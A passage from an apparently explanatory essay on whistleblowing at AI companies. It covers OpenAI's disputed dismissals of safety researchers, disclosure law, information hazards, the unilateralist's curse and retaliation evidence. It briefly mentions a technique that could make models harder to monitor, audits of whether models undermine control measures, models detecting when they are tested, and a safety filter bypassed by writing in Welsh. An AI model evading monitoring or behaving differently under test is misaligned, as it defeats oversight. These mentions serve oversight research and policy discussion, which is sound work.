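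All three denied being the source of a September article in *The Information*, a technology news site, about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their work on this problem. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but said the company had never put that accusation to them.

They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

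OpenAI replied on X the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each researcher had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

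### What is established and what is disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited the handling of sensitive information as the reason. Wang agrees that she opened the email. Nobody disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR.

They disagree about whether Korbak and Balesni told outsiders more than their jobs allowed, whether the company's rules were clear at the time, and what the motive for the firings was. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and believed the company had punished the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

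The researchers' accounts are more detailed than OpenAI's, but the researchers are defending their reputations. In its October statements, OpenAI did not identify a document, a recipient or a rule. It may have had good reasons, since employers often avoid discussing former staff in public, and describing the information could have revealed more of it. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

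OpenAI could settle one part of the dispute without revealing any secrets by publishing the rules on outside groups that applied in August. If they clearly forbade what Korbak did, his complaint about unclear rules would fail. But that would not rule out a bad motive, because a company can enforce a rule against its critics and ignore the same conduct by others. To judge whether that happened, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI had treated other employees in similar cases.

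### From the letter to December

Soon after the first reports, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's models paused until independent oversight existed.

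The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to restrict auditors' access. OpenAI did not drop METR. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo.

Their fear about access was better founded. On 12 September Altman had promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had been negotiating for tight control before it dismissed anyone, so the dismissals may not have caused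 the restrictions.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Two and a half years earlier, OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over information shared with outsiders. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account he gave in a podcast interview in June 2024.

He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or research secrets. A few colleagues and managers read it, and most called it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. He said the company's leaders were very unhappy about this and that the human resources department gave him an official warning.

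OpenAI dismissed him several months later for leaking. He had shared a document about safety and security with outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and such sharing was normal at the company. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, although it had already published a similar timetable. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't written the security memo.

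OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment. It later told the *New York Times* that his concerns had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of the incident and said it had told the board about it before he joined.

Like Korbak and Balesni, Aschenbrenner said that he had followed the working norms of the time and that OpenAI had later treated ordinary contact with outsiders as misconduct. In both cases, the researchers have publicly described events in detail, while the company has given only an outline. Two similar accounts are more worrying than one, but vague rules and sudden enforcement could explain both without any plan to punish critics.

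Aschenbrenner's case is distinctive because he sent his memo to the board, and so was still reporting within the company. If his account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for a step that every form of graduated disclosure encourages people to take before going outside. His account also fits poorly with Achiam's description of a company where staff could say what they liked about risk if they kept its secrets, though Achiam was talking about public statements on catastrophe, not complaints about the company's own security.

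### Should the law protect sharing with a safety group?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reserved judgement on the 2026 dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. In the post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one, but said OpenAI could still have been wrong to fire the researchers.

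Good reasons support his view. Anybody can start a group and say it works on AI safety. If the law protected disclosures to all such groups, an engineer could choose one run by friends, or one whose staff often move to a rival company. Federal officials who leak trade secrets can go to prison, whereas a nonprofit that has signed nothing may face no more than a lawsuit. Companies might also respond to such a law by keeping their safety researchers away from sensitive projects, which would leave fewer people able to notice a problem.

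Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch make the opposing case in a *Fortune* article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026). Turner has worked at a leading AI company, and Scorah and Koch help whistleblowers. They argue that under voluntary self-policing, a company shares only what it wants and hides the rest. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that outside investigators found at least one other incident before OpenAI revealed it. In their view, a company that promises to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismisses people for doing so is policing its safety staff rather than itself.

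Their argument is mainly about the companies' power to choose what outsiders see, and exposes a weakness in Bullock's position. An evaluator can test only the models and records a company provides, and may not know what to ask for. If the tester could tell METR that 400 runs had timed out, METR could request the logs and recount them in an afternoon. A government official who received the same tip might have nobody on staff who understood it. Many AI dangers also involve no lawbreaking, so officials may have no power to act on them.

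But OpenAI's delays show only that companies shouldn't be the sole judges of what to share, not that each employee should be free to choose who receives it. A capable regulator with the power to demand records would solve much of the problem without giving secrets to private groups.

Until such a regulator exists, the most defensible rule would protect disclosures to a short list of approved organisations. Britain already has a similar official list for child welfare disclosures, which includes a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children. An approved AI evaluator could accept a legal duty of confidentiality that allowed it to pass evidence of danger to officials but not to publish it. The law would protect insiders only for disclosing information relevant to a danger, so an engineer who sent the evaluator a plan of the company's data centres would not be protected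 unless the plan showed a serious problem.

The government would then decide who was on the list, and it might leave out the most critical groups. But insiders would know in advance whom they could tell, and the three OpenAI researchers say they didn't know that.

This rule could protect Korbak if METR were on the list and his messages concerned a danger. It might protect some of Balesni's conversations, though he was negotiating an industry agreement rather than reporting a danger. It would not protect Wang, because her dispute with the company was about opening an email.

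### When an auditor is an authorised recipient

Companies can avoid part of the problem by authorising outsiders to receive information. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, four commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". One was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

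An employee who answers such an auditor's questions is authorised to share information, but usually only within limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. An engineer who feared that someone had stolen model weights couldn't assume that either team was allowed to hear about it.

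Authorisation also doesn't stop a company from punishing an employee for what she tells the auditor. Korbak was an authorised contact, and he says OpenAI dismissed him for how he did the job. California's laws would probably not help someone in his position, because an outside auditor is neither an official nor part of the company. Under British law, however, a worker who tells an outsider through a procedure her employer has authorised has the same protection as if she had told the employer.

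American companies could offer something similar in their contracts by stating which subjects staff may discuss with auditors, letting them speak without a manager present, and promising not to punish honest mistakes about the limits. OpenAI's pilot has protocols for assessors' discussions with employees, for disputes and for publication, so the company has begun to write the kind of rules the three researchers requested.

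An auditor who hears about a danger must also decide whom to tell if the company ignores it. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would let readers know that the work had been restricted but not necessarily what it had found. American law gives the auditors of listed companies clearer instructions. If they find a serious illegal act and managers don't deal with it, they must tell the board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditors must send their report to the SEC themselves, whether or not they resign. AI auditors have no such duty under a voluntary accord, and Congress would have to create one.

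## How much to reveal, and the danger of acting alone

An insider who reports a danger has to decide how much to hand over, as well as whom to tell. The tester could send a regulator one sentence about the timed-out runs, or she could send the company's whole test archive, including 160 answers that give useful help with dangerous biology.

### Sorting information by the harm it could do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that describes many kinds. Some facts, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, are dangerous because people can use them directly. Sometimes the bare idea is enough, because a competent team that learns something is possible also learns that it is worth trying. A warning can also draw the wrong people's attention to facts that were already public. An insider who removes the instructions from a document may therefore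 still do harm by revealing that they exist.

| What she might reveal | Harm if it spreads | Who outside might need it |
|---|---|---|
| That a concern exists | Little, though it may point to whoever raised it | Anyone who could look into it |
| A test result | Shows rivals and attackers roughly what a model can do | People who rely on the safeguard |
| Internal messages | Exposes colleagues' private remarks and unrelated plans | Investigators asking what managers knew |
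| Security details | Lets thieves in until someone fixes the weakness | People who can fix it |
| Methods that make models more capable | Helps every other developer, including careless ones | Occasionally an evaluator judging the pace of progress |
| Model weights | Lets anyone run the model without its safeguards | Hardly anyone |

The order is only a rough guide. "The true rate is 18%" and "the filter fails when the request is in Welsh" are both test results, but an attacker can do little with the first, while from the second he learns exactly what to type. Details of a security hole, on the other hand, do little harm once the company has closed it.

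Weights are at the bottom because nobody can get them back once they are released. A thief can copy the files as often as he likes and train the safeguards out of the model. An insider also doesn't need to publish the weights to prove that a model is dangerous, since a regulator who doubts a safety result can test the model on the company's own computers.

### Revealing the least that lets someone act

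An insider should usually reveal the least that lets the recipient deal with the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to treaties. States that agreed to limit large-scale AI development would want to check on each other without letting inspectors steal their models, data or code. One of the report's six methods is a "narrowly scoped, non-public" whistleblower programme. An engineer in such a programme could give inspectors the address of a hidden data centre and a rough count of its chips, but say nothing about the models running there. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work, because their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

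Security researchers have practised limited disclosure for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the maker more reason to hurry.

A similar scheme for dangerous AI capabilities would need a coordinator, because the AI company often can't fix the problem alone. Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model can break into the control software of power stations. Her company can withhold the model, but another developer may have an equally capable one within months, and only the software's makers and the stations' operators can fix the flaws. She would report the capability to a government office, which would tell those firms what to repair before the public heard about it. The firms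 would need to know which software was vulnerable, but not how the company had trained the model.

A fixed deadline would work less well here, because publishing an attack that still works would help attackers. If the office did nothing, she could instead announce that she had reported a serious danger and nobody had dealt with it.

How much the tester has to reveal depends on what the recipient can find out without her. Her manager can open the logs himself, so he needs only the run numbers. A regulator with the power to demand records needs to know which ones to demand. She can explain that in one sentence that contains no dangerous biology: "Ask for the logs of the 1,000 biology requests and count the runs that timed out."

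A reporter can't demand evidence, so she would have to give him some, such as the scoring program and a list of the 1,000 runs with their outcomes. These would show that the program had counted 400 timed-out runs as refusals. But to confirm that 160 of the reruns gave useful help, someone who understands the biology would have to read the answers. A biologist at an outside evaluator could do this under a confidentiality agreement and tell the reporter how many were useful, so that the answers never reached a newspaper.

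### Warnings that nobody can check

An insider can also reveal too little. After current and former AI staff published their Right to Warn letter in June 2024, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, criticised people who speak through "opaque open letters" without connecting their fears to particular products or decisions. The article found one specific complaint in the *New York Times* interview that accompanied the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said some OpenAI employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, without proper testing. Microsoft denied the claim.

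Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin, and the signatories could add that they were asking for permission to say more. But the Bing complaint was specific enough for reporters to put to Microsoft, because it named a company, a product and a missing step. Microsoft later reversed its denial and told the *Times* that small tests of Bing had used an early version of what became GPT-4 before a joint safety board had reviewed it. Kokotajlo's more general charge, that OpenAI was "recklessly racing", gave reporters nothing comparable to ask about.

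The same complaint came up in February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning of a world "in peril". In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

### What Jacob Coxon revealed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

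The posts contained no document, test result or account of a particular decision. Coxon came closest to inside information in a remark quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Without naming anyone, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people "express fear privately". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

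He did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failure either. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would do so later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also said that models can detect when someone is testing them, but Anthropic had already described this in its published reports.

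Some journalists thought Coxon had not blown the whistle at all, because he had revealed no non-public information about either company. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News making this point. Krietzberg is right that Coxon revealed no secrets, but a person can report a danger without revealing one. Coxon later did so before officials, telling the New York City Council on 5 October that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (*'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, Jamaica Observer, 2026).

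The more serious criticism was that nobody could act on what he said. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear he stirred up would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini pointed out that he had not identified a project to stop, a warning sign that managers had ignored, or a law to pass.

People could check one of Coxon's claims, about what AI researchers believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. These replies are good evidence that the fear is real and widespread at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it is justified, because Hubinger and Marks work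 in the same environment as Coxon did and may share its mistakes. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes this argument. He thinks that Coxon is sincere but that nobody has proved that self-improving AI systems would cause the disasters Coxon predicts. Lambert wants the companies to share more of what they know so that other scientists can study the problem.

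Coxon's finances also suggest that he was sincere. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he could not profit by exaggerating how powerful its technology was. Mills reports that he still had equity in OpenAI, but accusing that company of recklessness was unlikely to raise its value.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a similar resignation post in 2024 by Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, and about one million for Sharma's. He thinks timing explains much of the difference, because the public had become far more hostile to AI data centres. He also cites research by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often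 people hear it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right.

But Coxon did get politicians' attention. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Forlini also suggests that a warning without details may encourage other insiders to speak, because they will feel less pressure to prove everything. That may be true, but an official whom Coxon had persuaded would still not know which records to request from Anthropic. Coxon could have helped, without breaching any confidence, by listing the oversight steps he expected companies to skip. Officials could then have asked whether the companies were still taking those steps.

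### The unilateralist's curse

An insider with detailed evidence has to consider why her colleagues, who have seen the same evidence, haven't published it. They may be afraid, but they may also have noticed a danger in publication that she has missed.

Physicists faced this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their work on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Within days of the team's April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about a possible nuclear explosive. Joliot-Curie meant no harm and had reason to think that someone else would soon publish, but by publishing he made the decision for everyone.

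*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can act alone. Whoever most overestimates the benefits of acting tends to decide for everyone. Adding people to the group makes this worse, even if they are careful and well-meaning, because it raises the chance that at least one of them makes a large mistake.

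If each of n people independently discloses with probability p, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one discloses is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

To find p, suppose that disclosure would do more harm than good, with a true net value of −1 unit. Each person estimates this value with some error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and one unit is their standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. A person discloses if her estimate is above zero, which happens only if she errs by more than one unit in favour of disclosure. The probability of that is 16%.

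If five people have the information and each independently has a 16% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. If they voted and followed the majority, the chance of disclosure would be 3%.

Requiring everyone to agree causes the opposite problem. Suppose the true value of disclosure is +1 unit, so it would do more good than harm. Each person now has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and if any one of the five can veto it, the group blocks it 58% of the time. Companies can create this problem unintentionally, for example when a safety report has to pass through five managers, any of whom can stop it.

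Voting is risky when a colleague might report the plan, but an insider can correct for the unilateralist's curse on her own by disclosing only when she estimates a larger benefit. If each of the five disclosed only when her estimate was above 0.83 units instead of zero, the chance of a harmful disclosure would fall from 58% to 16%, the same as for a single insider with a threshold of zero. They would still make more than 98% of the good disclosures.

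| Who decides | Chance that a harmful disclosure happens | Chance that a good disclosure happens |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any one of five, with the higher bar | 16% | Over 98% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

These figures assume that the five people make independent errors. Colleagues often don't, because they read the same memos and talk to each other. If all five relied on one misleading document and made exactly the same error, the chance that at least one would disclose would fall from 58% to 16%, but the chance that a majority would vote for a harmful disclosure would rise from 3% to 16%. Real teams are somewhere between these two cases. The model also assumes that everyone wants the best overall result, so it doesn't describe someone who leaks to hurt a rival.

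The unilateralist's curse matters most when a mistake is permanent. If one of the six people with access to the tester's logs posts the 160 answers online, the other five can't undo it. A mistaken confidential report to a regulator does far less lasting damage. An insider who reveals less, to fewer people, therefore has less reason to wait for her colleagues to agree.

### When nobody speaks

In the model, people disclose whenever they think it would be best for everyone. Real insiders also consider what will happen to them, and whistleblowers often lose their jobs. Suppose each of the five speaks only if they estimate the value of disclosure to be at least two units, to make up for the personal risk. If the true value is +1, each speaks with a probability of 16%, and the chance that nobody speaks is 42%. If fear raises the threshold to three units, that chance rises to 89%.

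People also wait for each other to act. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had participants listen over an intercom to what sounded like another person having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each independently had a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 1 − 0.69^5 = 84%, so the victim would have been no safer with five witnesses than with one. Reporting an employer is much riskier than fetching help, so the effect could be worse among the six people who can open the tester's logs. Each may assume that someone more senior has already raised the problem.

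Which error is more common probably depends on the information. An engineer who posts a new training method may become famous and get job offers from rival companies, while one who reports a false safety figure can expect mostly trouble. The curse is therefore a good reason to be careful about revealing methods and weights, but a weak reason to keep quiet about the 18%.

### Whom to ask before acting

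Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should talk to each other first, adjust their own judgement for the unilateralist's curse, or defer to what the group would decide. An insider can follow at least part of this advice without announcing her plans to the whole company.

A lawyer is usually the safest first person to tell, because she must keep the conversation confidential. She can say which disclosures the law protects and what the insider should leave out. But she probably can't judge whether a model is dangerous, and she owes her duty to her client rather than to the public.

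Trusted colleagues know the technical facts, and if they already have access to the information, the insider can discuss it with them without breaking confidentiality. She will learn more if she asks for their opinion before giving hers. The tester could show a colleague the scoring program and ask what it does with timed-out runs. If he finds the same fault without a hint, she has an independent check. If she starts by telling him that the company published a false figure, he may adopt her view, and he may also tell their manager.

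An outside adviser is less likely to share the team's assumptions. Without naming her company or the model, the tester can ask an expert on safety testing whether it is ever reasonable to count timed-out runs as refusals.

A standing advisory body could do this for many insiders, and there is a precedent. In 1940, after Szilard's informal pact failed, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. The committee could weigh each paper against others its author had never seen. An AI body would also need to hear from people whose employers wanted them to stay quiet, and to answer within days if a launch was close.

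### How secrets fail as groups grow

Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety, published its internal secrecy policy in 2022. In it, the company explains why it doesn't tell every employee everything by calculating the chance that 30 people all keep a secret. If each person is 99% reliable, the chance is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% reliability it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. This is the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse, except that p now includes slips of the tongue as well as deliberate leaks. Smaller groups are more likely to keep a secret, so six people at 95% reliability have the same 74% chance as 30 people at 99%.

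The policy therefore limits secrets to people who need to know them. Each secret project has a written list of those people, and a coordinator (at the time, the chief executive) has access to every project. Staff may say that they are working on something secret but nothing more about it. Anyone who intentionally breaks the policy, including a senior manager, loses their job.

The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of more capable AI, and expressly excludes facts that would merely embarrass the company. But staff may not even reveal that Conjecture is interested in using a published technique to train models faster, because this could draw other developers' attention to the technique.

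The company can make information about a private project public only if every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted outside advisers agree. With five members, the members' veto alone would block a good publication 58% of the time on the assumptions above. This may be acceptable for a method that speeds up AI, since the company can still publish later but can't take a publication back. The rule would work badly for the tester's figure, because customers would keep relying on the false 2% for as long as her colleagues disagreed.

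Keeping groups small also protects secrets that ought to come out. If 30 people know that a company is hiding a danger, and each has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them will reveal it. If only three people know, the chance is 14%. A company that divides its work into small secret projects will therefore have few employees who could warn anyone about any one danger.

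## Retaliation and the channels meant to prevent it

An insider who wants to report a danger, even to her own manager, has to guess what her employer will do to her afterwards. Most of the evidence on how employers respond comes from other industries, and much of it concerns people whose cases became famous.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker studied 30 whistleblowers for *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. They picked cases at random from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's lists of notable whistleblowers, excluding any before 1970. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries and are mostly American. For each case, they usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on interviews, news reports and academic articles, and filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the reports.

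They left a field blank when the sources didn't settle it, so many of their results are ranges. The lower figure applies if none of the unclear cases had the feature, and the upper figure applies if all of them did.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Employer or others retaliated | 57–67% |
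| Whistleblower suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Employer unjustly dismissed the whistleblower | 20–30% |
| Whistleblower received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

At least a third of the whistleblowers raised their concerns internally before going outside their organisation. Nearly all showed moral motives, but at least a third also seem to have had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Four people sought anonymity and had it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

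An insider can't use these percentages to estimate her own risk of retaliation. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 100 of them face retaliation. The public learns of 20 of those 100, because they sue or talk to reporters, but only 10 of the other 900. A sample of the 30 well-known cases would then put the rate of retaliation at 67%, when the true rate is 10%. Such a sample could also understate the rate, because whistleblowers whom nobody believed seldom get onto a list. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only reports that eventually succeeded. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a figure near 60%.

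The figure for anonymity is probably the least reliable, since people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which AI insiders anonymously raised safety concerns through journalists. Over a longer period, it found only six AI whistleblowers who gave their names.

### How much wrongdoing tips reveal

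Ganz and Koch credit whistleblower protections with exposing 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They take these figures from Katyal's law review article, so the data are at least eight years old. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a similar pattern in its 2024 report on 1,921 cases, in which tips revealed 43% of the frauds and internal audits 14%. But only about half of those tips came from employees, and many of the others came from customers and suppliers, so the whole 43% can't be attributed to whistleblower laws. All these figures are shares of detected frauds, and nobody knows how many went undetected.

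AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page from its campaign to get developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms that received more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. This suggests that a low number of reports is not a good sign. But well-run firms may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines.

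Evidence from inside AI companies is much thinner. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and ran an anonymous survey. It concluded that many don't know about their employer's reporting system, don't understand it or don't trust it. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on how to report. AIWI gives neither the number of participants nor the share who distrusted their channels, so its findings don't show how common the distrust is.

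### Whether reporting inside is more dangerous

According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had first reported inside their company. Partly for this reason, the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, urges insiders to be very cautious about internal channels.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In the survey that Gold drew on, more than 95% of whistleblowers tried to solve the problem internally first. If that is typical, people who report internally first would suffer about 95% of the retaliation even if internal reporting were no riskier than external reporting.

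A different comparison makes internal reporting look worse. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had reported internally first. Suppose that, of every 100 whistleblowers, 75 report internally first and 25 go straight outside, and that 19 of the first group and 1 of the second suffer retaliation. The retaliation rates would be about 25% and 4%. But award winners are an unusual group, and people who go straight to the SEC can often hide their names from their employer. The difference may therefore show only that employers punish the people they can identify.

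An employee who reports only internally can also lose legal protection. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protections for securities whistleblowers don't cover someone who has not reported to the SEC. An engineer who thinks her company has deceived investors may therefore be safer if she tells the SEC as well as her manager.

### How an employee proves retaliation

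Employers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for reporting a danger, so the employee usually has to prove the motive from circumstances. Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step test, which California already uses for its general whistleblower law and for SB 53:

1. The employee must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. It does not have to be the main reason.
2. The employer must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This is a stricter standard than the one she had to meet.

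Suppose the tester copied logs to her own laptop against the rules, and the company dismisses her six weeks after she reports the 400 timed-out runs, giving the copying as its reason. She finds an email, sent the day after her report, in which her manager asks how to get rid of her. The email probably satisfies the first step. The company then has to show that it would have dismissed anyone who copied logs. If two of her colleagues did the same last year and only received warnings, it will probably lose.

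Without the email, she would have little evidence of retaliation except the timing. If 1,000 employees in an industry raise concerns, and 2% of staff lose their jobs in any three months for unrelated reasons, 20 of those employees would lose their jobs within three months of reporting even if nobody retaliated. If employers dismissed another ten in revenge, retaliation would explain only a third of the 30 job losses. Timing is even weaker evidence when the employee works in safety, because raising concerns is part of the job. If a tester reports a concern every month, any dismissal will come within a month of a report.

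An employer may also have planned the dismissal before the insider made the report. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a retaliation claim partly because the employer had been considering an employee's transfer before it learned of her lawsuit.

Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation under its general whistleblower law when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Ganz and Koch want the same presumption in AI laws. In the example above, it would cover all 30 dismissals, and employers would have to explain the 20 innocent ones. This seems fair, because employers hold the records that would explain them. But a manager could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91.

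Winning a retaliation case may not repair the damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, so the maximum fine is less than a week's pay. An employee can also sue for damages, but about half of that pay is equity, which whistleblower statutes don't explicitly mention. An engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country before a court hears her case.

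Former staff can face pressure too. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) reports that Meta obtained an order barring her from disparaging the company, and that a British member of Parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta replied that she had signed her non-disparagement agreement voluntarily.

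### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in early January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's planned "adult mode", which would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had told colleagues that the company couldn't reliably keep this content from teenagers and that its safeguards against child-exploitation material were too weak.

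Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI gave a different reason for firing her, saying she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denied discriminating against anyone. OpenAI told the *Journal* that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

If she sued under California's general whistleblower law, which covers only suspected lawbreaking, she would probably have to rely on her warning about child-exploitation material. She would then have to connect the warning to her dismissal. If she succeeded, OpenAI would need strong evidence of the discrimination and of how it had treated other executives who did something similar.

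Outsiders can't judge which account is right without knowing when the man complained and whether the investigators reported to executives who wanted adult mode. OpenAI could hardly publish those details without exposing him. OpenAI's reason is at least separate from her safety work, whereas the misconduct alleged in the October dismissals included the researchers' contact with safety groups.

Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a California lawsuit by an engineer who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly warned about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. This case may produce more evidence because a court, unlike reporters, can order both sides to hand over emails.

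### What the companies have published

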